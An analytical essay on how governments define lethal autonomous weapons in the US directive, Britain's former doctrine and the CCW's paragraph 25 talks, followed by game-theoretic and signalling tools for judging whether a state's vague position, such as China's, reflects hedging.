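The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition depends on what the weapon can do, so a weapon that can do both is autonomous even if a crew watches it and can override it. The directive excludes mines and unguided munitions and puts "semi-autonomous" weapons in a separate class. A Senate bill on the US government's govinfo site describes that class in much the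 same way, as weapons for which a human operator has already selected the "individual targets or specific target groups", though the weapon may track and identify potential targets by itself.

The United States gives up little by defining these weapons so broadly, because the definition bans nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit their development or use. The directive's definition determines which ones senior officials must review before development and fielding. The same primer describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", although US warships have for decades carried guns that meet the directive's wording. The primer's phrase is therefore a poor guide to how many weapons the directive covers.

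Britain's former definition was also based on capability, but it described a capability that no machine had. In its 2011 military doctrine, and again in 2017, the Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing its own course of action. The government also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Under that definition, the promise ruled out nothing that Britain could have built. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of other governments, and Britain has since dropped it.

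The weapons a definition covers can also change while its wording stays the same. "Understanding" an intent sounded like science fiction in 2011, but a drone swarm whose commander types a goal and whose software works out the plan would come close to doing that today.

### The argument over paragraph 25

The CCW's own characterization of autonomous weapons is in paragraph 25 of the expert group's September 2026 report. The December 2025 draft covered a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counted even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. By June 2026, the text also excluded weapons when the personnel behind the attack had determined "the specific target or group of targets". Norway called this version "a marked step back".

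When the group met on 31 August, Israel asked to replace "can" with "designed to", which India also preferred. China wanted the text to cover weapons designed to kill people. It also wanted to delete the sentence that keeps a weapon covered even if a human programmed its set of potential targets, because that sentence might cover ordinary missiles. Without it, a government could argue that any programming by a human exempts a weapon. China's 2022 definition of autonomy also tends to exclude weapons, because human intervention at any point in the task is enough to disqualify them.

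That afternoon the chair offered "that operate together to identify, select, and engage". India liked "to" as a middle way between "can" and "designed to". Ireland objected to it for much the same reason, because it could refer to a system's design and intent. Israel and Greece preferred "to" when the debate resumed on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia, the United States and Britain wanted "can" back. The opponents of a treaty did not all choose the narrowest word here, contrary to what an analyst might have assumed.

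The chair's redraft also added "with lethal force", because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without a reference to killing. Panama asked what would happen if a civilian lost a limb and survived. Belgium feared the phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-lethal weapons. Norway had already objected to including death in the definition, since nobody could then classify a weapon until after it had fired. South Korea answered that the word "can" solved this, because the text would then describe what a weapon is able to do, not what happens in a particular attack. Switzerland suggested plain "force", and the United States was open to it.

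China went further than the chair's wording and proposed to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", but the chair refused. Russia, by contrast, said it would settle for a reference to lethal consequences or lethal impact.

The dispute over "specific group of targets" concerned the exclusion. The ICRC warned that a group might mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. A commander could then pick "tanks", leave the weapon to choose among them, and claim that a human had determined the target. Pakistan's delegate said that in that case "the second sentence undoes the first". Many states preferred "group of specific targets", and Brazil named Russia among them, although Russia had just rejected that wording. Norway accepted the chair's word order after he explained it. In Norway's examples, the exclusion would apply to one vehicle with a known licence plate or to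 "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not to three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield, even if the operator had named each of them.

The distinction matters legally because commanders must verify what they attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) concludes that nobody can complete the duty to verify when switching the weapon on, because the duty concerns the actual object the weapon later attacks.

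The last phrase, "and the moment of engagement", came from Brazil's concern about the time between launch and strike. A fire-and-forget missile, which needs no help after launch, flies so briefly that its crew still knows the situation when it strikes. A loitering munition might search for one specific target for hours or days while the situation around the target changes. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement", which the chair shortened to "the moment".

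Türkiye saw that the exclusion now had two conditions and opposed the addition as "a stricter and narrower exit door". Pakistan read it the same way and welcomed it. Nigeria feared that the words would broaden the exclusion, but an added condition narrows it. Singapore and Britain objected that nobody can fix in advance the moment at which a torpedo or missile reaches a moving target. Britain proposed "circumstances" instead, and the United States proposed "the timing of the attack".

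Israel wanted to delete the phrase, arguing that the human has made the critical judgment once personnel have chosen the target. China noted that armies had used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and suggested that the moment "may also be taken into account". Singapore proposed similar wording for the anticipated circumstances. Brazil objected that a state could then exclude a weapon from the definition even if its operators had no idea what the conditions of the attack would be. Brazil was right about the effect of China's wording, which lets a state ignore the moment.

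*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the opening of paragraph 25 of the report adopted on 4 September, which describes weapons and components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". The opening includes both the reference to killing that some states wanted and the capability test that others wanted.

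Hours before the adoption, the chair stated his understanding of the paragraph for the record in a formal meeting, according to the United Nations transcript. He understood the words "is capable of" to apply to everything that follows them, including the loss of life, so neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. In his reading, a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the system selects within it, the exclusion does not apply.

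The chair asked for comments, and no delegation disputed this reading. Their silence doesn't bind them, but a government that argues for a purpose test in 2027 will have to explain why it didn't object. The chair's explanation covered who picks the target but not how long the weapon may search for it, so a munition that searches for one named vehicle for three days is still the hard case. On 31 August, Norway had described the relation between the two sentences on targets as "constructive ambiguity" for later work to address.

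### Six weapons under five readings

The anti-vehicle mine in the table has a simple fuse and no self-destruct timer. In automatic mode, the ship's gun finds and shoots incoming missiles while the crew watches and can stop it. The crew of the anti-radar munition cannot call it back. The swarm searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks them without its operator's approval, but the operator can recall it. A pilot picks the AI-guided drone's target on a video feed, and software steers the final approach if jamming cuts the link. The last weapon is imaginary. Nobody can stop it, it kills whatever it meets, and it learns new abilities on its own.

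| Weapon | China: all five traits | China: any one trait | US directive | Britain's former definition | CCW paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | No | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| Ship's close-in defence gun | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recallable swarm | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI-guided drone | No | Yes | No | No | No |
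| Unstoppable learning weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Number caught | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 or 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Consequence | Ban | Ban | Possible senior review | Britain would not develop it | Falls under the agreed elements |

The entries are judgments, and governments would contest some of them. The mine is doubtful under paragraph 25 because it is unclear whether a fuse "identifies" anything. China calls passively triggered weapons non-autonomous, and Britain did not want the paragraph to cover munitions already in use, and it named mines among them. The imaginary weapon is doubtful under Britain's definition because a machine could kill regardless of its orders without understanding them.

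Under the cumulative reading, which requires every listed trait, China's ban covers only the one weapon here that does not exist. The "any one" reading would ban every weapon here, because lethality is on the list and all of them are lethal. It would also ban rifles, so it is implausible. In practice, the choice between "and" and "or" therefore matters less than how many of the traits China would require.

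Removing conditions one at a time shows which ones exclude weapons from the definition. Without the evolution condition, the mine comes close to qualifying, though the soldiers who laid it can still lift it. Removing the indiscriminate killing condition as well makes the anti-radar munition qualify. The gun and the swarm still don't, because people can stop them. If China agreed to drop only the evolution condition, its ban would look more serious but would affect hardly any modern weapons. An offer to drop both conditions would be a real concession, since it would put at least one existing type of weapon at risk of a ban.

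China's wording of 31 August would have cut paragraph 25's clear entries in the last column from four to one, and that one would have remained only if the imaginary weapon's makers had meant it to kill people. The mine is designed to destroy vehicles, the gun to stop missiles, the anti-radar munition to hit radars and the swarm to attack armour. None of them is "designed primarily to cause death to persons", even though all can kill. Norway made the same point in general terms on the same day, saying that design intent would leave only anti-personnel systems in the text.

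The drone's entry depends on how its crew uses it. If the same drone has a second mode in which it picks its own targets, it can do everything described in the opening words of paragraph 25, but it falls under the exclusion whenever a pilot has chosen the specific target. The characterization therefore depends on both what the weapon can do and what its users did in a particular attack. An outsider who examined the wreckage could establish what the drone was capable of, but probably not whether a pilot had chosen the target.

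### Whether a definition has to be narrow

China, India and Czechia all warned the group against an overly broad description. Delegates would waste time on old weapons, and defensive systems might fall under rules meant for something else. Czechia was thinking of air and missile defence, which has to react within seconds. These worries are reasonable, and a ban on everything in the US column would be unworkable because navies will not give up the guns that protect their ships.

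A narrow definition can still be hard to apply. China's ban is both narrow and imprecise. Its paper does not specify whose expectations a learning weapon must exceed, or by how much, and China itself encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution". Britain's former definition was also narrow, and it gave no way to tell when a machine counts as understanding an intent. The American definition covers far more weapons and is easier to apply.

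A state can also define autonomous weapons broadly and then apply different rules to different weapons within the definition. The Defense Department does this when it exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. Norway proposed the same approach for the CCW. It saw no harm in covering ships' guns, because they raise no particular concern about human control and later rules could regulate them lightly. Pakistan added that a characterization by itself neither prohibits nor permits anything. Norway also argued for starting with a broad definition because negotiators can narrow one more easily than they can widen it.

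A broad definition can also cause problems. The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, questions the chair's assurance that "operating together" means the same as the earlier phrase "functionally integrated". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different parts may find, check and strike a target on different days. Read literally, paragraph 25 could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can send data to one, and states might then have to review the sensor's legality too. India has a related concern about civilian technology, since most such components have peaceful uses.

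The agreement on paragraph 25 is also weaker evidence than it looks that a broad definition can win consensus. The Italian Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining these weapons, but the chair spoke only of a "working characterization", which creates no obligation and which the parties may later modify. Governments that accepted it in September gave up no weapons, and they may fight much harder over the same words once a prohibition depends on them.

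A narrow ban therefore does not prove bad faith, and the analyst should look at what the government offers for the weapons its ban leaves out. China offers national regulation for "acceptable" weapons and nothing specific for the anti-radar munition. It also joined the consensus on paragraph 25 without withdrawing its five traits. The two positions are compatible because paragraph 25 describes the weapons under discussion, while the five traits define the few that China has offered to ban.

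## Finding out why a position is vague

The five traits China lists show which weapons it would give up, but not why it chose those traits, and a forecast of its position depends on the reason. A government that is vague because its engineers cannot yet say what is possible may accept a sharper rule in a few years, but one that is vague because it is building something the rule would ban will probably still refuse.

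### Seven explanations

A state may keep its position vague because it expects to want a weapon that a precise rule would restrict. It may also be unsure how the technology will develop. A ministry that cannot tell what drone swarms will do in ten years has good reason not to define them. One way to distinguish these motives is to offer a precise rule with a review clause, so that the parties can revisit the wording every few years. The clause addresses most of the objection if the state is unsure, but very little of it if the state is protecting a particular weapon.

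A position can also be vague because ministries disagree, and this leaves other signs. If the foreign ministry wants a treaty and the defence ministry does not, the position paper uses a phrase that both can accept. The ministries then tend to describe the same weapons in different words, and the delegation receives its instructions late.

A government may also be vague because it is addressing two audiences, such as campaigners abroad and arms makers at home, and wants each to be able to read its words as it prefers. Constructive ambiguity, which is meant to make agreement easier, is simpler to recognise because the joint text is open to different readings, as the 2023 mandate was, while the state's own papers stay clear.

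Sometimes a state is vague about what its weapons can do rather than about its view of the law. It may want rivals to wonder whether its drones can attack without an operator, and it would then refuse inspections even if its legal position were clear. Türkiye's insistence that the September report did not oblige anyone to share source code is consistent with this motive, but equally with an arms exporter's wish to protect trade secrets.

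A state that lags behind may want a rule that stops the leader. If so, its definition will probably be precise about the leader's weapons and loose about its own.

| Explanation | What its diplomats say in private | Response to sharper wording | What changes the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping options open | As vague as in public | Refuses, or asks for a narrower text | It no longer needs the weapon |
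| Uncertainty about the technology | Vague, but they explain what they do not know | Accepts if the parties can revise it | New tests and studies |
| Disagreement at home | Depends on the ministry | Delays and waits for instructions | A new minister or government |
| Two audiences | Often clearer | May accept it behind closed doors | One audience stops mattering |
| Easing agreement | Clear, as in its own papers | Accepts if the others do | The others settle their dispute |
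| Deterring by doubt | Vague about what its weapons can do | Accepts definitions, refuses inspection | The threat recedes |
| Binding a rival who is ahead | Clear about the rival's weapons | Accepts if it restrains the rival more | It catches up |

### Honest but vague messages

Vagueness need not be a sign of bad faith. The standard demonstration is *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Its main theorem is correct, although Kono and Kandori (2021) had to repair the proof.

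In the textbook version of the model, a speaker knows a number *m* between 0 and 1, while the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. The speaker sends a message, which doesn't itself affect either side's payoff, and the listener then chooses an action *y*. The listener does best when *y* equals *m*, and the speaker does best when *y* equals *m* + *b*. Both sides know *b*, the speaker's bias. For arms talks, let *m* be how much autonomy a state's defence needs and *y* how much the other governments allow. If they knew *m*, the other governments would allow exactly that much, but the state wants slightly more, say *b* = 0.05.

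If other states believed any exact number they heard, a state that needed 0.50 would say 0.55, and the others would soon stop believing such reports. So a state can credibly report, at most, the range in which its need lies.

The cut-offs between intervals follow from one condition. On hearing an interval, the listener picks its midpoint. A speaker whose need falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the messages on either side, or it would prefer to lie. Its ideal action therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints:

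*a*ᵢ + *b* = ½ [ (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

This simplifies to (*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ) = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, or 0.2 in this case. Three intervals of length *x*, *x* + 0.2 and *x* + 0.4 must add up to 1, which gives *x* = 0.133 and cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth interval would require *x* to be negative, so at most three messages are possible. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in *Strategic information transmission*, found the same cut-offs by computer, along with two cruder solutions, one with two messages divided at 0.4 and one with a single message that conveys nothing. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only the single-message solution is possible.

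The intervals are longest at the end towards which the speaker is biased. "We need very little autonomy" puts the state's need between 0 and 0.13, while "we need a lot" could mean anything from 0.47 to 1. An analyst can therefore expect to learn more when a state admits it can do without something than when it claims to need it. The model also implies that a state will be more precise with allies than with rivals, because its allies' interests are closer to its own.

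Laboratory tests broadly support the theory. According to *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less information when the players' preferences diverged, as predicted, but they consistently revealed more than the theory predicts. Delegates reading out a text that several ministries have cleared may reveal less than the senders in these experiments.

### Speaking to two audiences

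A statement's credibility can depend on which audience hears it. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and two listeners who each act on what they believe. Suppose the speaker is a government that knows whether it would accept real limits on its weapons, and the listeners are foreign governments and its own army. The invented numbers below show what the government gains when an audience knows the truth instead of believing the opposite.

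| What is true | Foreign governments know it | The army knows it | Both know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would accept limits | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| It would not accept limits | −1 | +3 | +2 |

If this government spoke privately to foreign governments, it would promise to accept limits whether or not it meant to, so they could not believe it. If it spoke privately to the army, it would deny that it would accept limits, and the army could not believe that either. In public, it gains 2 by telling the truth, whether or not it intends to accept limits, and nothing by lying, so both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

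Farrell and Gibbons call the opposite case subversion. Suppose the government gains 1 from being honest with foreign governments, whether or not it would accept limits, but loses 3 if the army learns that it would. It can then be honest in private, but its public statements convey nothing. Farrell and Gibbons suggested treaty talks as an example, since making every negotiating statement public might leave "only vacuous posturing". A state that is clearer in private is therefore probably worried about a second audience. A state that is no clearer in private may still have two audiences, because under mutual discipline its private statements are less reliable than its public ones.

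Even a government that could speak credibly in public may prefer not to. Suppose that foreign governments treat it as willing to accept limits while they are unsure of its position, and that its army, equally unsure, plans for no limits. By the table's payoffs, staying vague then earns the government 3 whether or not it would accept limits, and speaking plainly earns it 2. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom stay with the firm as long as neither knows who will get it.

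*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* applies similar reasoning to Taiwan. In that model, American vagueness deters China, which acts as if the United States would defend the island, while Taiwan keeps arming as if it had to defend itself without American help.

### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Governments can also be vague about what weapons they have. Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and he kept outsiders guessing in both periods. When he told his inner circle that the weapons were gone, he refused to remove outsiders' doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies.

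*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models such cases. A strong country faces a weak one that can pay to develop advanced weapons, though the attempt may fail. The weak country then admits or refuses inspectors, and the strong one decides whether to attack. The strong country's leader may be someone who would attack in any case, someone who never would, or an opportunist, who attacks if they think the weak country is unarmed.

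If inspections always reveal the truth, opportunists attack every unarmed country, which gives weak countries a strong reason to arm. If nobody knows which countries are armed, some opportunists hold back, and weak countries get some of the protection of weapons without buying them. Secrecy can therefore reduce the number of weapons. An armed country also has a reason to keep quiet, because showing its weapons might convince the other side that its leader would pass them to terrorists.

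This works only when weapons are neither too expensive nor too cheap. If they cost too much, the weak country would not build them even if others could see whether it had them, so the strong country gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the weak country will probably build them anyway. The doubt must also have some basis, since a country known never to invest deters nobody. The weak country also takes a risk, because some opportunists will attack it when it is in fact armed.

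A state that won't discuss its autonomous weapons may have fewer of them than its rivals fear, so an analyst should not assume that it has many.

### Where diplomacy departs from the models

All three models assume that the speaker knows what it wants. They don't cover a government that does not understand the technology or whose ministries disagree, so an analyst who relies on them alone will read every vague position as strategic.

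In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener also decides alone, whereas a CCW delegation that fails to persuade the others can still block a decision. It therefore has less reason to reveal anything to influence the result. The model's speaker talks once, to one listener, about one quantity, while delegations meet for years and discuss many issues together. This can help the listener, since Krishna and Morgan (2018) note in *Cheap Talk* that a decision maker learns more through longer exchanges and by consulting additional experts. An analyst can do both by returning to the same question at each session and asking other delegations that know the programme.

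Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) point out that talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. For example, a state that would call for limits on its rival under any circumstances reveals nothing about its own intentions by doing so.

Farrell and Gibbons leave out both reputation and the possibility of checking a claim. Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes, but drones would be harder to inspect because a system's appearance does not show how autonomous it is, as Kania (2020) observes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*.

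Adversaries may also learn more from talk than these models imply. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that a threatened state can find allies, build arms or strike first, as well as give in or stand firm. A hostile statement may therefore provoke a reaction that hurts the state that made it, so even cheap talk can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions.

### Why China's definition is narrow

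In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako reads China's position as deliberate hedging. He argues that because China would ban only weapons with all five traits, it can support a ban that leaves out most of the autonomous weapons it is developing, a stance he calls "undeniably comfortable". China left the list unchanged through the 2025 sessions and said it would support a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which Mako takes to mean after states agree on definitions and scope.

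Kania had reached a similar view in 2020. She noted that no military seemed interested in a weapon that nobody could stop. She also linked China's position to "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain and discredit opponents while avoiding constraint oneself.

The Chinese members of the expert group whom Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023) did not consider the definition narrow. They expected rapid advances to soon produce weapons with no human oversight at all, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this account, the ban is a precaution against weapons that could soon exist.

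The interviews are weak evidence on their own, because a delegate whose government was hedging would give the same answer. Even if the delegates are sincere, their view may not explain the text, since other officials may have approved it for other reasons.

China's response to sharper wording suggests that its position is vague because it is hedging. Paragraph 25 bans nothing, but when the expert group debated it, China still asked for wording that would have left out most existing weapons. Other governments also feared that the text would cover old munitions, so the request isn't conclusive. Uncertainty about the technology is a weaker explanation, since a government that was unsure in 2018 would probably have revised at least one trait by 2025.

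China already had a broader definition. Kania found that the Chinese military's official dictionary of 2011 defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which requires neither learning nor indiscriminate killing. The difference between the definitions may not be deliberate, however. Chinese military writers use "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", so the diplomats and the army may not have reconciled their vocabularies, or they may disagree.

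The two-audience explanation also fits, along with hedging. In October 2019 China's delegate told the General Assembly's debate on conventional arms that a binding instrument was necessary "to prevent automated killing by machines", a phrase that would cover far more weapons than the five traits do. Campaigners could welcome the speech while the army carried on under the narrower list.

The desire to bind a rival explains the delegates' remark about the United States better than it explains the definition. A ban that covers no American weapons cannot restrain the United States, though voting against it might embarrass the Americans. Deterrence also explains little, because proposing a ban conceals nothing about China's arsenal.

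Hedging is the most likely main reason, but three kinds of evidence could change that judgment. One is whether China would drop the requirements of indiscriminate killing and evolution. Its delegates say they fear weapons outside human control, which two other traits, full autonomy and impossibility of termination, already describe. If that fear drives the policy, China should be willing to drop the requirements. If it refuses, it is probably protecting weapons like the anti-radar munition.

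China's condition about ripeness can also be tested. The parties adopted a working characterization in September 2026, so part of the agreement on definitions that China asked for now exists. If China meant the condition, it should move towards supporting a binding text before the group reports in 2028, or say what is still missing. Setting new conditions instead would suggest that it was hedging.

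The third kind of evidence would come from the Chinese military. In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the American directive on autonomous weapons. An internal order that barred its forces from fielding weapons outside human control, even ones that hit only lawful targets, would be much better evidence of sincerity than another interview.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) also compares one body of evidence with several explanations. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports the explanation they already favour. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and all the relevant evidence, then draws a grid with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, marking in each cell whether the evidence is consistent with the hypothesis. The analyst discounts evidence that fits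 every hypothesis equally well, since it does not help to choose between them, and selects the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The analyst then checks how far the result depends on a few items of evidence and notes what future events would overturn it.

American and British government handbooks recommend ACH, but there is little experimental evidence that it improves judgment. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which 50 British intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to learn the method or not. All of them then had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and twelve pieces of information about him. The most likely tribe had a probability of 46 per cent.

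| What the analysts did | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion consistent with their own analysis | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Training made analysts more attentive to which evidence mattered, but no more accurate. It also seems to have led them to ignore how common each tribe was. Only five of the trained analysts relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as the method requires, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it after half a day's instruction. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the trained analysts' probabilities were less coherent and slightly less accurate, but it used the same group of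 50 analysts, so it is not independent confirmation.

Other tests of ACH were also discouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, a MITRE study of 24 people, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in participants without analytic experience. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues' *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* found that, among 191 law students, those who learned ACH judged a suspect's guilt no differently from those who had only read about bias.

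The table of seven explanations resembles an ACH grid, and the China case shows how such a grid can mislead. If the analyst marks evidence only as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, the delegates' denial counts against hedging. But China would very likely issue that denial even if it were hedging, so the denial is weak evidence against it. The analyst also needs to consider how common each explanation is before looking at the case, which most of the trained analysts failed to do with the tribes. Joint texts from consensus talks are often vague simply to ease agreement, so the analyst needs strong evidence before attributing a vague phrase in one to a single state's strategy.

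ACH also treats the hypotheses as mutually exclusive, but a government can want to keep its options open because it is unsure about a technology. When two explanations both fit, an analyst can ask which one would have to stop being true before the state changed its wording. For China, the analyst would ask whether it would still insist on all five traits if its engineers could tell it exactly what the weapons will do.

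## Judging how much a stated position reveals about intentions

China's delegates describe their narrow definition as a precaution, but they would probably say the same if it were a hedge. Much of what governments say about AI weapons is weak evidence of their intentions for the same reason. Under signalling theory, which economists and political scientists have developed since the 1960s, a statement counts for more the harder it would be for an insincere government to make.

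### Commitments, indices and reassurance

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, began with the problem of threats that nobody would believe because carrying them out would ruin the state that made them. *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) retells his comparison with two climbers roped together, one of whom threatens to throw the other off the cliff. One of Schelling's remedies was to give up one's own freedom to choose. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a promise not to build a weapon is more believable from a government that has scrapped the production line.

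In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A state can easily send a signal whatever it intends. *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* explains that an index takes too much effort or money to fake, or is too much a part of what the state is. Trager's examples are population and resources. A speech in Geneva is a signal, while a trained brigade of drone operators is close to being an index.

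*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs when they take a step that is immediately expensive whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that would hurt them only if they broke it, usually because voters or other observers would punish them for backing down. This punishment is called an audience cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this raises the risk of war.

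Vagueness alone is only slight evidence that a government is insincere, because honest governments can be vague too. In theory, if a state that means to keep a promise loses nothing by making it clear, an honest state should make the clearest promise it can, and a vague one should look suspicious. Trager notes that leaders often hedge anyway, and that theorists have not settled how to explain this.

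Unlike a threat, an arms control promise has to show that a state will hold back. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that states can reassure each other when trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. The signal must be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but not so risky that an honest state won't send it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and reported strong support for it.

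*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three reasons to be less hopeful about reassurance outside the laboratory. Military restraint can expose even a peaceful state to third parties, so honest states may send only weak signals that dishonest ones can copy. A rising state has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough not to. And an observer may not know whether a concession concerns something important, so an insincere state can present a concession on a minor issue as a major one. An offer to ban "fully autonomous" weapons can mislead in this way, since the listener may think it covers the drones now in development.

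### Four kinds of cost

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the state bears a loss and in whether that loss depends on what it does next. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differences allow four combinations and named the two missing from Fearon's account. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in a 2023 brief.

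| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does payment depend on its conduct? | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Licensing rules for algorithms, large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
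| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

The table sorts signals by type of cost but doesn't show which signals separate honest states from dishonest ones. A test facility is expensive, but a government planning to break an agreement would also build one, because it also wants working weapons. A vote constrains a government only if somebody would punish it for changing course. Yoder's criterion is better than expense. It treats a signal as credible to the extent that a dishonest sender would lose more than it gains by sending it.

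Quek also tested how people react to each type of cost. Sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible than a free one only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed the sender, not whether the sender deserved to be believed, so they are more useful to a government designing a signal than to an analyst reading one.

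### The calculation

Suppose an analyst starts with a 40 per cent probability that a state will comply with a planned rule. The state then makes a statement that 90 per cent of compliers and 80 per cent of defectors would make. Out of 100 such states, 40 are compliers, of whom 36 make the statement, and 60 are defectors, of whom 48 make it. So 36 of the 84 states that make the statement are compliers, and the probability rises only to 43 per cent.

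Now suppose that 60 per cent of compliers and 10 per cent of defectors would make the statement. Then 24 compliers and 6 defectors would make it, and the probability that a state making it is a complier rises to 80 per cent. Fewer compliers make this statement than the first, but it is much better evidence of compliance because so few defectors make it.

The likelihood ratio is the share of compliers who would make the statement divided by the share of defectors who would. It is 90/80, or 1.125, for the first statement and 60/10, or 6, for the second. Multiplying the starting odds of compliance by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, a 40 per cent chance of compliance is odds of two to three, and multiplying by 6 raises them to four to one, or 80 per cent. A statement with a ratio of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, even if it is made on a formal occasion.

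An analyst can do the same calculation for a state that could have sent a signal but did not. The last row of the table uses invented figures for accepting inspections.

| Signal | Compliers who would send it | Defectors who would send it | Forecast if sent | Forecast if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap statement | 90% | 80% | 43% | 25% |
| Costly statement | 60% | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| Accepting inspections | 30% | 3% | 87% | 32% |

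When a state makes a statement that is easy to make, the forecast barely changes. Refusing to make it is informative, because even most defectors would have made it. Accepting inspections changes the forecast more than refusing them does. Acceptance more than doubles it, while refusal lowers it by only 8 points, because many honest states would turn inspectors away to protect military secrets.

The percentages are judgments, and the forecast is most sensitive to the share of defectors who would make the costly statement. If that share is 20 per cent rather than 10, the forecast falls from 80 to 67 per cent. If it is 5 per cent, the forecast rises to 89. To estimate the share, an analyst can imagine being a defence minister who intends to cheat and ask what the statement would prevent the ministry from doing. A second analyst should make a separate estimate, because observers differ in what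 they find credible. Yarhi-Milo argues that personal biases and organisational interests influence which indicators of an adversary's intentions people believe, so leaders and their intelligence agencies may read the same evidence differently.

### An offer to ban weapons nobody has

A government's offer to ban only weapons that nobody can stop and that kill whatever they meet may reveal little about whether it would accept limits on weapons it could actually use. A government that would refuse all such limits loses nothing by making the offer, and campaigners may even count it among a treaty's supporters. A government that would accept real limits might make the offer too. If, for example, 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would make it, the offer is only weak evidence of which group a government belongs to.

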